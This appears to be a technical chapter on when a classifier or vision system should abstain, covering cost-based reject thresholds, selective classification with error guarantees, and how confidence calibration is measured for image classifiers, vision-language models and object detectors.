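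### From costs to cut-offs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs $c$. If the top class has probability $p_{(1)}$, asserting it has an expected cost of $1 - p_{(1)}$. Asserting is therefore at least as cheap as declining when

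$$p_{(1)} \ge 1 - c$$

A penalty of 0.1 for declining gives a threshold of 0.9. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, without labelled images.

For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as two cut-offs. The system asserts the positive class if its probability is above $1 - c$, asserts the negative class if it is below $c$, and declines in between. Only the range in which the probability falls matters, so with $c = 0.2$, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same assertion.

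These cut-offs mirror each other because both kinds of error cost the same. A vehicle needs separate costs. Let $p$ be the probability of an obstacle, $c_{FN}$ the cost of asserting "clear" when there is one (a false negative), $c_{FP}$ the cost of asserting "obstacle" when there is none (a false positive), and $r$ the cost of "unknown". Correct assertions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

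- "obstacle": $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$
- "clear": $p\,c_{FN}$
- "unknown": $r$

Asserting "obstacle" is no dearer than "unknown" when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le r$, and asserting "clear" is no dearer when $p\,c_{FN} \le r$. Solving each for $p$ gives the rule:

```
if p ≥ 1 − r/c_FP:   assert obstacle
else if p ≤ r/c_FN:  assert clear
else:                unknown
```

There is a band for "unknown" only if the lower cut-off lies below the upper one, which means

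$$r < \frac{c_{FN}\,c_{FP}}{c_{FN} + c_{FP}}$$

If the loss from "unknown" is greater than $c_{FP}c_{FN}/(c_{FN}+c_{FP})$, one of the two assertions always has a lower expected loss. The engine should then use a single cut-off at $p = c_{FP}/(c_{FN}+c_{FP})$, where both assertions have the same expected loss.

Suppose the loss is 1,000 for a missed obstacle, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for an "unknown". To minimise expected loss, the agent believes there is an obstacle if the probability of one is above 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, believes there is none if the probability is below 1/1,000 = 0.001, and records "unknown" in between.

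| Probability of an obstacle | Cost of "obstacle" | Cost of "clear" | Cost of "unknown" | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 950 | 1 | "obstacle" |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 850 | 1 | "unknown" |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 50 | 1 | "unknown" |
| 0.005 | 9.95 | 5 | 1 | "unknown" |
| 0.0005 | 9.995 | 0.5 | 1 | "clear" |

When an image has a 5% chance of containing an obstacle, asserting "clear" has fifty times the expected loss of looking again, even though the image looks like clear floor. A denial threshold of 0.1 would be right only if a missed obstacle had a loss of 10, the same as a false alarm. Raising $r$, the loss for looking again, to 5 narrows the band to between 0.005 and 0.5, and the band disappears when $r$ reaches about 9.9.

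The value of $r$ depends on what the agent does when it receives neither belief. A vehicle that slows down and takes another image loses a little time. A vehicle whose second plan has the guard `~B obstacle` drives on, so "unknown" has an expected loss of $1{,}000p$, the same as "clear". This program can only stop or drive, and the best single cut-off is 10/1,010, or about 0.0099. An engine that asserts `obstacle` to this agent only at scores of 0.9 or above has a threshold about ninety times too high.

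Only the ratios between the costs matter, since multiplying all three by the same number does not change the cut-offs. The engineer therefore has to decide how many unnecessary second looks are worth accepting to avoid one collision. In this example, the number is 1,000. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, argue that statistics cannot settle which error is worse and that whoever is accountable for the process has to decide.

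### When the score is not a probability

The derivation uses $p$, the true probability of an obstacle, but the engine has only the network's score. Suppose the network is a binary classifier whose logits are twice as large as they should be. Doubling the logit squares the odds, so the true odds are the square root of the score's odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the true odds are 3 to 1 and the true probability is 0.75. A score of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999, so the true odds are about 1 to 32 and the true probability is about 0.031.

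| Cut-off on the score | True probability there | Cost for which this would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | False alarm: 4, not 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | Missed obstacle: 33, not 1,000 |

The thresholds are still 0.9 and 0.001, but the engine now behaves as if the loss from a missed obstacle were 33. It asserts "clear" for images with up to a 3% chance of an obstacle, at an expected loss of up to 31 each, when "unknown" would have had a loss of 1. Retraining the network can cause this change even if nobody edits the thresholds.

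Brom and Weigang measured the effect with models that choose among options written in text, here the possible meanings of a user's request. They expressed losses in human reviews and assumed that a wrong automatic action is as bad as ten reviews, which puts Chow's threshold at 0.9. At this threshold, an overconfident version of Laya, an open-weight model, had an average loss of 0.99 per request, barely below the loss of 1 from sending every request to a person. Recalibration reduced it to 0.79. When an error counted as a hundred reviews, the loss was 3.04 before recalibration and 1.28 after it, so sending every request to a person would have been better in both cases. Jev, a commercial model whose scores are closer to true probabilities, had a loss of 0.248 at the 0.9 threshold. A threshold that Brom and Weigang fitted to Jev's observed losses did only slightly better, at 0.234.

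Scores can also be too high for one class and too low for another. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that no single threshold then gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. Setting a higher threshold for the overestimated class and a lower one for the underestimated class can restore that trade-off. On optical and radar remote-sensing images of English farmland with five kinds of ground cover, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule, which uses one threshold for all classes, at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they tuned both rules on the same pixels they used to compare them, which favours separate thresholds because there are five to adjust instead of one.

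### Choosing the threshold from observed errors

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubt that engineers can name meaningful costs in many applications, such as an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They start from a target error rate instead. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system asserts something, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. An engineer can then look for the threshold that gives the highest coverage at an acceptable risk.

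Reading the threshold straight off the curve is unsafe, because the search stops where the observed error rate only just meets the target. The true rate is then about as likely to be above the target as below it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), replaces the observed rate with an upper bound:

1. Collect $m$ labelled images that played no part in training, and sort them by score.
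2. Choose a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails.
3. Set the threshold to the score of the middle image. Among the $n$ images that reach it, count the $e$ errors.
4. Calculate the upper bound $b$ on the true error rate.
5. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it. Repeat from the middle of the remaining range, for $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds in all.

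The bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ errors or fewer among $n$ images if the true error rate were $b$. A higher true rate would make so few errors even less likely. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ accounts for the search trying $k$ thresholds, any of which could show few errors by chance. With 5,000 images, the search takes 13 rounds, so $k = 13$. If three of 1,000 accepted images are wrong, the observed error rate is 0.3%. At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound would be about 0.77% for a single threshold fixed in advance, but it is about 1.1% when the threshold is one of 13 tried. The guarantee applies to the bound that the search returns, so the engineer should check that this bound is below the target.

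Geifman and El-Yaniv ran the method with $\delta = 0.001$ on three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10 (ten classes), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), and the larger ImageNet. The table gives the coverage on separate test images.

| Target error rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | No threshold needed | 59.5% | 65.0% |

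The error rate on the test images stayed below the bound in every case. The networks are from 2017, and stronger ones would have higher coverage. The method is still in use, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

SGR works without calibrated scores because it uses them only to sort the images. Doubling the logits of a yes/no score changes the scores but keeps their order. The search would then return a threshold of 0.988 instead of 0.9, and the engine would accept the same images. If the scores sort the images badly, coverage falls, but the guarantee still holds.

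The drawback is lower coverage, which Brom and Weigang measured for several methods. Each method used 1,000 labelled requests in Portuguese to look for a threshold at which the model would be 99% accurate on the requests it decides alone. They repeated this 10,000 times with different samples. The table compares SGR with choosing the threshold directly from the observed accuracy and with Learn then Test, which tests thresholds from the strictest down and stops at the first failure.

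| Method | Jev: missed the target | Jev: decided per 1,000 | Fine-tuned Laya: missed the target | Fine-tuned Laya: decided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 39% | 848 | 41% | 953 |
| Learn then Test | 1.4% | 338 | 1.9% | 851 |
| SGR | 0.2% | 156 | 0.2% | 776 |

SGR and Learn then Test, the two methods with a bound, were each allowed to fail 5% of the time. SGR failed far less often than that, which lowered its coverage, so Learn then Test is usually the better choice. Thresholds based on observed accuracy failed more than 5% of the time in 147 of 190 comparisons, while Learn then Test did so in none.

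All these methods assume that future inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the labelled sample. When that assumption fails, accuracy can miss its target. With a threshold chosen to give 95% accuracy on English requests, Jev reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a study of power-grid safety checks, drops the assumption by labelling a random sample of the inputs the system receives in use. The guarantee then covers the batch from which the sample came. For a vehicle, someone would have to label the recorded images after the drive, too late to change what the agent believed during it.

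### Errors that an average hides

An engine can have a low selective risk and still fail completely on one class. If one image in a hundred shows an obstacle, an engine that always asserts "clear" misses every obstacle, yet it has full coverage and its 1% error rate meets a 1% target.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, limit the error rate separately for each true class. Their method has two cut-offs with "indecision" between them. One limit caps the share of obstacles that the engine reports as clear, counting only obstacles about which it asserts something. The other caps the share of clear scenes that it reports as obstacles. The method searches pairs of cut-offs on held-out data and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that both limits hold together. The guarantee still holds if obstacles become more or less common, as long as the mix of images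 within each class stays the same.

They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset used for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with a limit of 25% on both errors. An older method that had to classify everyone typically kept one error below 25% but left the other well above it. With indecisions allowed, both errors were typically below the limit. An engine could still meet any such limit by nearly always returning "unknown", so its acceptance rate, meaning how often it gives an answer, needs checking too. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a single guarantee that covers both the acceptance rate and the error rate, and it also uses two thresholds.

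### How many labelled images it takes

Suppose an engineer has fixed the cut-off for "clear" and wants to show that at most one "clear" assertion in a thousand is false. If the true error rate were 0.001, the chance of $n$ correct assertions in a row would be $0.999^n$, which falls to 5% at $n = 2{,}995$. About 3,000 assertions without an error would therefore show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.001. The rule of three gives this sample size as three divided by the error rate.

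| Error rate to rule out | Error-free assertions needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Meeting the 0.1% target requires 2,995 assertions if none are wrong, about 4,740 if one is wrong, and about 6,300 if two are. A network that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail the error-free test. Even a network with a true error rate of 0.0002, a fifth of the target, passes only 55% of the time. If the engineer uses SGR to find the cut-off on the same images, splitting $\delta$ over 13 rounds raises the error-free requirement to about 5,560 assertions.

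Images that the engine reports as "unknown" don't count towards these totals, and neither do near-copies. At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames cover five minutes of driving, perhaps along one corridor, so they are far from independent. Bounding the share of obstacles that the engine reports as clear takes about 3,000 images of obstacles. If one image in a hundred shows an obstacle, that means collecting about 300,000 images in total.

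Even with a bound of 0.001, an engine that asserts "clear" ten times a second could be wrong once every 100 seconds on average. The bound limits only the average error rate, so it is weaker than the cut-off of 0.001 derived from costs, which applies to each image separately. If 99% of the images that the engine calls clear have no chance of an obstacle and the other 1% have a 10% chance, the average is still 0.001, but each assertion in the second group has an expected cost of 100.

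### Learning when to answer "unknown"

The methods so far keep the network's ranking of images by confidence, which may be poor. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with a perfect ranking, which places every correct prediction above every wrong one. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network was right on 93.5% of images, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered that many without an error. It actually answered 78.6%, with an error rate of 0.9%.

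Part of that gap comes from truly ambiguous images, and part comes from ranking errors, which order-preserving recalibration cannot remove. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100 with three types of network, an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of five separately trained networks, narrowed the gap most. They also recommend training a small extra network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether its answer is right. According to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), the best score for an input is, in theory, its likelihood among correctly classified inputs divided by its likelihood among misclassified ones. Nobody can observe this ratio directly, so every practical score approximates it. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) likewise cites an argument by Mohri and coworkers that declining to answer based on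 confidence is generally suboptimal.

*DEGRE*, a system that Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, learns when to decline to classify a medical image. An ensemble of three or five networks classifies each image. A small gating network, trained on held-out images, then predicts the chance that the ensemble's answer is wrong. It uses the highest averaged class probability and the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is larger when they are more evenly spread. The system declines if the predicted chance of an error is above a threshold. Across twelve datasets, the gate reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) by an average of 68.2% compared with a confidence threshold on a standard ensemble.

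The individual results make the average look less decisive. On a head-scan dataset for detecting bleeding, the area for five networks fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089. The published percentages fit a test set of 30 images. At the chosen thresholds, the standard ensemble would have answered 25 of these and the gated ensemble 28, with two wrong answers each, so gating gave three more correct answers.

The source of the gain is also unclear. Nguyen Hong and colleagues describe the entropy as a measure of disagreement between the networks, but they calculate it from the averaged prediction, which does not show whether the networks disagreed. In a yes/no task, the highest probability determines the entropy, so the gate uses no information beyond that probability. It can beat a confidence threshold there only by sometimes trusting a less confident answer over a more confident one, or because the two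 systems differ in some other way, such as the weight given to each network. The gain may be real, but disagreement between the networks cannot explain it in yes/no tasks.

A learned gate is harder to inspect than a threshold. When a threshold rule returns "unknown", an engineer can see that the obstacle score was 0.85 and the rule required 0.9, and can trace the 0.9 back to the error penalties used to set it. A gate returns "unknown" because a second network predicted an error, and that network needs its own training data and testing. DEGRE's gate has only two inputs, so an engineer could plot all its decisions on one chart, but this isn't possible for a network that reads hundreds of internal features.

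SGR's error guarantee still holds when the score is a gate's output, because SGR accepts any score that sorts the images. The guarantee requires the engineer to apply SGR to labelled images that were not used to train the classifier or the gate.

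## How well does a network's confidence match its accuracy?

A cut-off calculated from costs works only if the scores behave like probabilities. If the engine asserts `obstacle` at 0.9, nine out of ten images that score 0.9 should show an obstacle. A network whose scores match observed frequencies is calibrated. Researchers use several versions of this definition, which differ in how many of the scores they cover.

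### Definitions of calibration

The most common version covers only the predicted class. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted class, $\hat{p}$ its confidence and $y$ the true class. The network has top-label calibration if, for every value $q$,

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = q) = q$$

Of all the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are then right. Class-wise calibration requires the same of every class's score, including the scores of classes that did not come out on top:

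$$P(y = c \mid p_c = q) = q \quad \text{for every class } c$$

Full-vector calibration takes all the scores together. If $p$ is the whole list of scores for an image, then for every possible list $v$,

$$P(y = c \mid p = v) = v_c \quad \text{for every class } c$$

If a classifier is calibrated, then among all images it scores 0.85 for "obstacle", 0.12 for "clear floor" and 0.03 for "shadow", 85% show an obstacle, 12% clear floor and 3% a shadow. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) give this definition in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* but measure top-label calibration, which they consider more practical.

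Full-vector calibration implies both top-label and class-wise calibration. Top-label calibration does not imply class-wise calibration, which an engine needs if it has separate thresholds for belief and denial. For example, the engine denies "shadow" because that class scored 0.03, but top-label calibration covers only the winning class's score.

### Calculating the gap

A test set rarely contains many images with a confidence of exactly 0.85, so researchers sort predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

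$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of images in bin $m$. Take 100 predictions in three bins:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
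| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. Overall, the average confidence is 0.84 and the accuracy is 0.77, a difference of 0.07. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute value of each gap, so the underconfidence in the lowest bin adds to the total instead of cancelling part of it.

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident, as the points for the last two bins would here. The diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, so a large gap may involve half the test set or only three images.

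### Measurements since 2017

Research from 2005 found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes/no tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small five-layer network, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence had risen much more than its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%. On ImageNet, two large networks had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%. Most of the networks they tested had ECEs between 4% and 10%. One exception, a network that read house numbers with a 2% error rate, had an ECE of only 0.4%, because a network that is almost always right has little room to be overconfident.

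Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no general trend toward worse calibration as accuracy increases, although these earlier results had suggested one. Newer families, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Two ViT models had ECEs of 1.0% and 1.7%.

In one comparison of two networks from the same family, one had an expected calibration error (ECE) lower by 0.009, while the other had an error rate lower by 0.08. When used in a system that may decline to answer, the more accurate network had a lower overall loss at every rate of declining up to 70%. An engineer choosing between networks should therefore not give up much accuracy for a small improvement in ECE.

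*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the opposite error in three recent networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. They were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. With such a network, an engine with a threshold of 0.9 would return "unknown" for many images that the network classifies reliably. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). The ranking changed on four collections of medical images, where ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet were better calibrated than the transformers. Calibration measured on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to calibration on other images, such as those from a warehouse robot's camera.

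The calibration of a vision-language model depends on how the model is used. CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, had an average ECE of 5.0% on four variants of ImageNet in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026). In the same paper, five methods that adapt the model to unlabeled images during use generally raised accuracy, but they also raised the average ECE to between 11% and 28%. If an engineer adds such a method after choosing a confidence threshold, the threshold no longer corresponds to the same accuracy.

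The kitchen robot's confidence that a shelf is clear comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) reports a similar measurement for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, on 13,077 yes/no questions about what two people in a map-reading dialogue both understood. When the model saw one speaker's map, its average confidence was 0.93 and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 18.5%.

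A model can also output its confidence as text. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most of the general-purpose and text-reasoning models had ECEs above 25% in the majority of settings and were systematically overconfident. Models trained to reason about images did better. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that vision-language models output nearly 100% confidence in objects that are not in the picture. An abstraction engine that applied a threshold to these confidences would assert that those objects are present.

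### Why confidence and accuracy come apart

The training loss partly explains this overconfidence. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy, which for one image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score of the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at a score of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can still reduce the loss by scaling up the logits, which raises the network's confidence without changing any prediction. Its confidence also rises on new images, including those it misclassifies.

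Guo and colleagues found that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 became better at choosing classes late in training while its probability estimates got worse. The loss on test images rose while the error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%.

They also found that ECE rose as they made networks deeper or wider, which gives the networks more capacity to fit the training images, and fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that these changes caused the miscalibration, and later evidence makes capacity alone an unlikely explanation. Within most of Minderer and colleagues' network families, larger networks had a slightly higher ECE, but size could not explain the differences between families.

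Theoretical results support the same conclusion. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simplified, mathematically solvable network. One Bayesian training method, which averages over many plausible weights, gave well-calibrated scores despite the large number of parameters. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs that even simple regression models with few parameters relative to their data can be overconfident.

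Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, has a clearer effect. One form, label smoothing, sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 and divides the rest among the other classes. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of gastrointestinal images, removing label smoothing raised the ECE of a ResNet from 2.5% to 4.5% and that of a ViT from 3.9% to 5.0%. Minderer and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of smoothing and found that it mainly lowers the average confidence. After they corrected each network's average confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE.

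Label smoothing could explain the underconfidence of recent networks. In Minderer and colleagues' collection, the only family that used it was also the only one with strong underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues name regularisation, architecture and large-scale pretraining as possible causes but did not separate their effects. The amount of pretraining data is the least likely of these. When Minderer and colleagues increased it from 1.3 million to 300 million images, one network's ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185.

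The form of the loss may also matter. CLIP is trained with a softmax across candidate texts, so raising one text's probability lowers the others. SigLIP, a similar model, learns a separate yes/no score for each pair of image and text. *Language as a Label* (2025) reports that a single temperature brought the confidence of CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP. The models differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the loss. Still, a designer who chooses separate yes/no scores so that "obstacle" and "path" can both pass a threshold may find that a single temperature corrects those scores less well.

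### What ECE hides from someone setting a threshold

A network can have a low ECE even when many of the beliefs drawn from it are false, because ECE averages over all inputs, while a high threshold selects a small and unrepresentative part of them. Suppose that 5% of images score 0.99 and the network is right on 80% of them, while all other images score lower and are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095, which would be excellent in any of the studies above. But an engine with a threshold of 0.99 asserts beliefs only for the 5%, and a fifth of those beliefs are false.

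ECE also doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a text classifier trained with and without deliberate label errors. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy, and its ECE was 7.0%. With 10% of the labels corrupted, its average confidence was 4.6 points below its accuracy, and its ECE was 6.4%. The ECEs are similar, but at the same threshold the first network would assert more false beliefs than its scores suggest, and the second would withhold more true ones.

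Errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose half the images in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 have a confidence of 0.91 and are classified correctly 97% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are classified correctly 93% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But an engine with a threshold of 0.98 would be wrong 7% of the time instead of the 1% implied by the network's confidence. With 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, so the ECE cannot show how the error rate above a threshold of 0.95 differs from the error rate above 0.999, the confidence in "clear" that the costs in the earlier example required.

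Using more bins introduces a different error, because each bin contains fewer images. If a perfectly calibrated network assigns ten images a confidence of 0.9, its observed accuracy on them will differ from 0.9 by an average of 0.07 by chance. With 1,000 images, the average difference is about 0.008. Minderer and colleagues found this effect large enough that, in one family of networks, more accurate models had a higher or a lower ECE depending on the number of bins.

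Good top-label calibration can also conceal a failure on one class. Take 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.9:

| Predicted class | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear floor | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Obstacle | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The top-label ECE is zero, yet 30% of the obstacle beliefs are false. If the two accuracies were swapped, the vehicle would drive based on false reports that the floor is clear.

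Measuring calibration separately for each class helps, but averaging the results over classes can hide poor calibration. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports a class-wise ECE of 0.03 for one uncalibrated network on CIFAR-10. For the same network, a version of top-label ECE that uses smooth weights instead of bins was 0.15, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was 0.24. The class-wise figure is low partly because most images score close to zero for most of the ten classes, and these easy scores dominate the average.

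Measured calibration error also depends on whether an engineer groups images by predicted or true class. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* reports an ECE of 18.5% for Qwen3-VL overall, 6% where the true answer was "yes" and 52% where it was "no". A calibrated model can also have a large error on one true class. For example, if 75% of the true answers are "yes" and a model always answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.75, its overall ECE is zero, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.25 on the true "yes" questions and 0.75 on the others. The 52% does show that Qwen3-VL was often confident and wrong when the true answer was "no". For the kitchen robot, those cases would be the shelves with a hidden jar.

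A calibrated score is not necessarily useful. Clarté and colleagues point out that a classifier has an ECE of zero if it scores each class at its overall frequency, whatever the input. If obstacles are rare, this classifier's obstacle score falls below the denial threshold on every image, so the engine denies that an obstacle is present even when there is one.

### Measures for a cut-off

Threshold calibration, in its simplest form, restricts the comparison to the inputs that the engine accepts. For a yes/no score $f$ and a threshold $t$, it requires

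$$P(y = 1 \mid f \ge t) = E[f \mid f \ge t]$$

where $y = 1$ means that there is an obstacle. The left side is the share of accepted images that show one, and the right side is their average score. In the example with 5% of images at 0.99, these are 0.80 and 0.99, so the gap of 0.19 is visible at once. The measure applies only to the chosen threshold, however, and a new threshold needs a new measurement.

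Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure that covers all thresholds together. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest weighted gap over any interval $I$ of scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{cutoff}} = \sup_{I} \bigl|E[(y - f)\,\mathbf{1}\{f \in I\}]\bigr|$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{f \in I\}$ is 1 if the score lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. A threshold $t$ corresponds to the interval from $t$ to 1. Rossellini and colleagues prove that this error never exceeds the exact ECE (ECE without bins) and can be estimated reliably from a limited sample. The exact ECE generally can't be estimated reliably from a limited sample when scores can take any value between 0 and 1.

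They also prove that a small $\Delta_{\text{cutoff}}$ limits how much recalibration can improve decisions. If a false alarm costs $\tau$ and a miss costs $1 - \tau$, the best threshold on a true probability is $\tau$. When that threshold is applied to the network's scores, no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can reduce the expected cost by more than $2\Delta_{\text{cutoff}}$. An older measure, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, gives no such guarantee. In their example, a network scores slightly above 0.75 whenever the event does not happen and slightly below 0.75 whenever it does. Its scores are very close to those of a calibrated network that always outputs 0.75, but a threshold of 0.75 makes every decision wrong.

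A small cutoff calibration error can still mislead at a high threshold. In the example with 5% of images at 0.99, it is 0.0095, the same as the ECE, because the weighting again shrinks a gap that affects few images. Rossellini and colleagues bound the gap within an interval by the error divided by the share of inputs in that interval. Here the bound is 0.0095/0.05 = 0.19, which equals the true gap. An engineer who uses this measure therefore also needs to know the coverage at the threshold.

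The guarantee about decisions is also loose in this case. With $\tau = 0.99$, asserting beliefs for the 5% has an expected loss of 0.0099 per image, averaged over all images, and withholding them has an expected loss of 0.0004. The difference is within the guaranteed limit of 0.019, but the loss from asserting is about 25 times the loss from withholding.

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) extends the idea to many classes and other kinds of loss. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) instead considers how to move the threshold when we know only an upper limit on a network's miscalibration.

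All these measures matter when someone treats a score as a probability, for example to calculate a threshold from costs. An engineer who sets the threshold with SGR does not need them.

### Why object detectors are a special case

A classifier gives every image a score for every class, whereas an object detector outputs a variable-length list of boxes, each with a class and a score. To check a box, researchers usually divide the area where it overlaps a hand-drawn box by the total area the two boxes cover. They count the detection as correct if the class is right and this ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is at least 0.5.

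Detection ECE (D-ECE) uses the ordinary ECE formula but replaces accuracy with precision, the share of detections that are correct. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) explains that precision is used because an image contains countless places with no object, so nobody can list all the correct decisions not to draw a box.

The score threshold decides which detections count toward a detector's detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) compared five detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A detector called RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE of the five at the usual threshold of 0.3, but the best at 0.7. A ranking published for one threshold can therefore mislead an engineer who uses another.

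Low-scoring boxes can also make a detector look better calibrated than it is at the scores high enough to become beliefs. If 100 boxes score 0.7 and half are correct, the D-ECE is 0.20. If the detector also outputs 900 boxes that score 0.02, of which 18 are correct, the D-ECE falls to 0.02. An engine with a threshold of 0.5 would receive the same 50 false beliefs in both cases.

An object that the detector misses has no box and therefore no confidence, so it cannot affect the D-ECE. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on daytime driving scenes in clear weather. The table shows their results on similar scenes, with the last two columns covering only people:

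| Detector | ECE | People found | Correct among "person" detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 55% | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 59% | 35% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 55% | 34% |

YOLO11m had by far the lowest ECE, yet it missed about 1,900 of the 4,242 people in the test images. Faster R-CNN missed fewer, although its ECE was nearly ten times as high. At night, YOLO11m's ECE fell to 0.014, but the share of people it found also fell, to 36%.

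The large ECE of DETR may come from its training as much as from its design. Mahin and colleagues gave all their detectors the same learning rate and number of training rounds, which may not suit all of them equally well. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR, a related detector, for longer and on larger images, its D-ECE on a set of street scenes fell from 13.8% to 2.9%.

Post-processing the network's output also changes the scores. According to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), Faster R-CNN's object scores are too low before the usual post-processing and too high afterwards. An engineer should therefore measure calibration on the detections that the abstraction engine receives.

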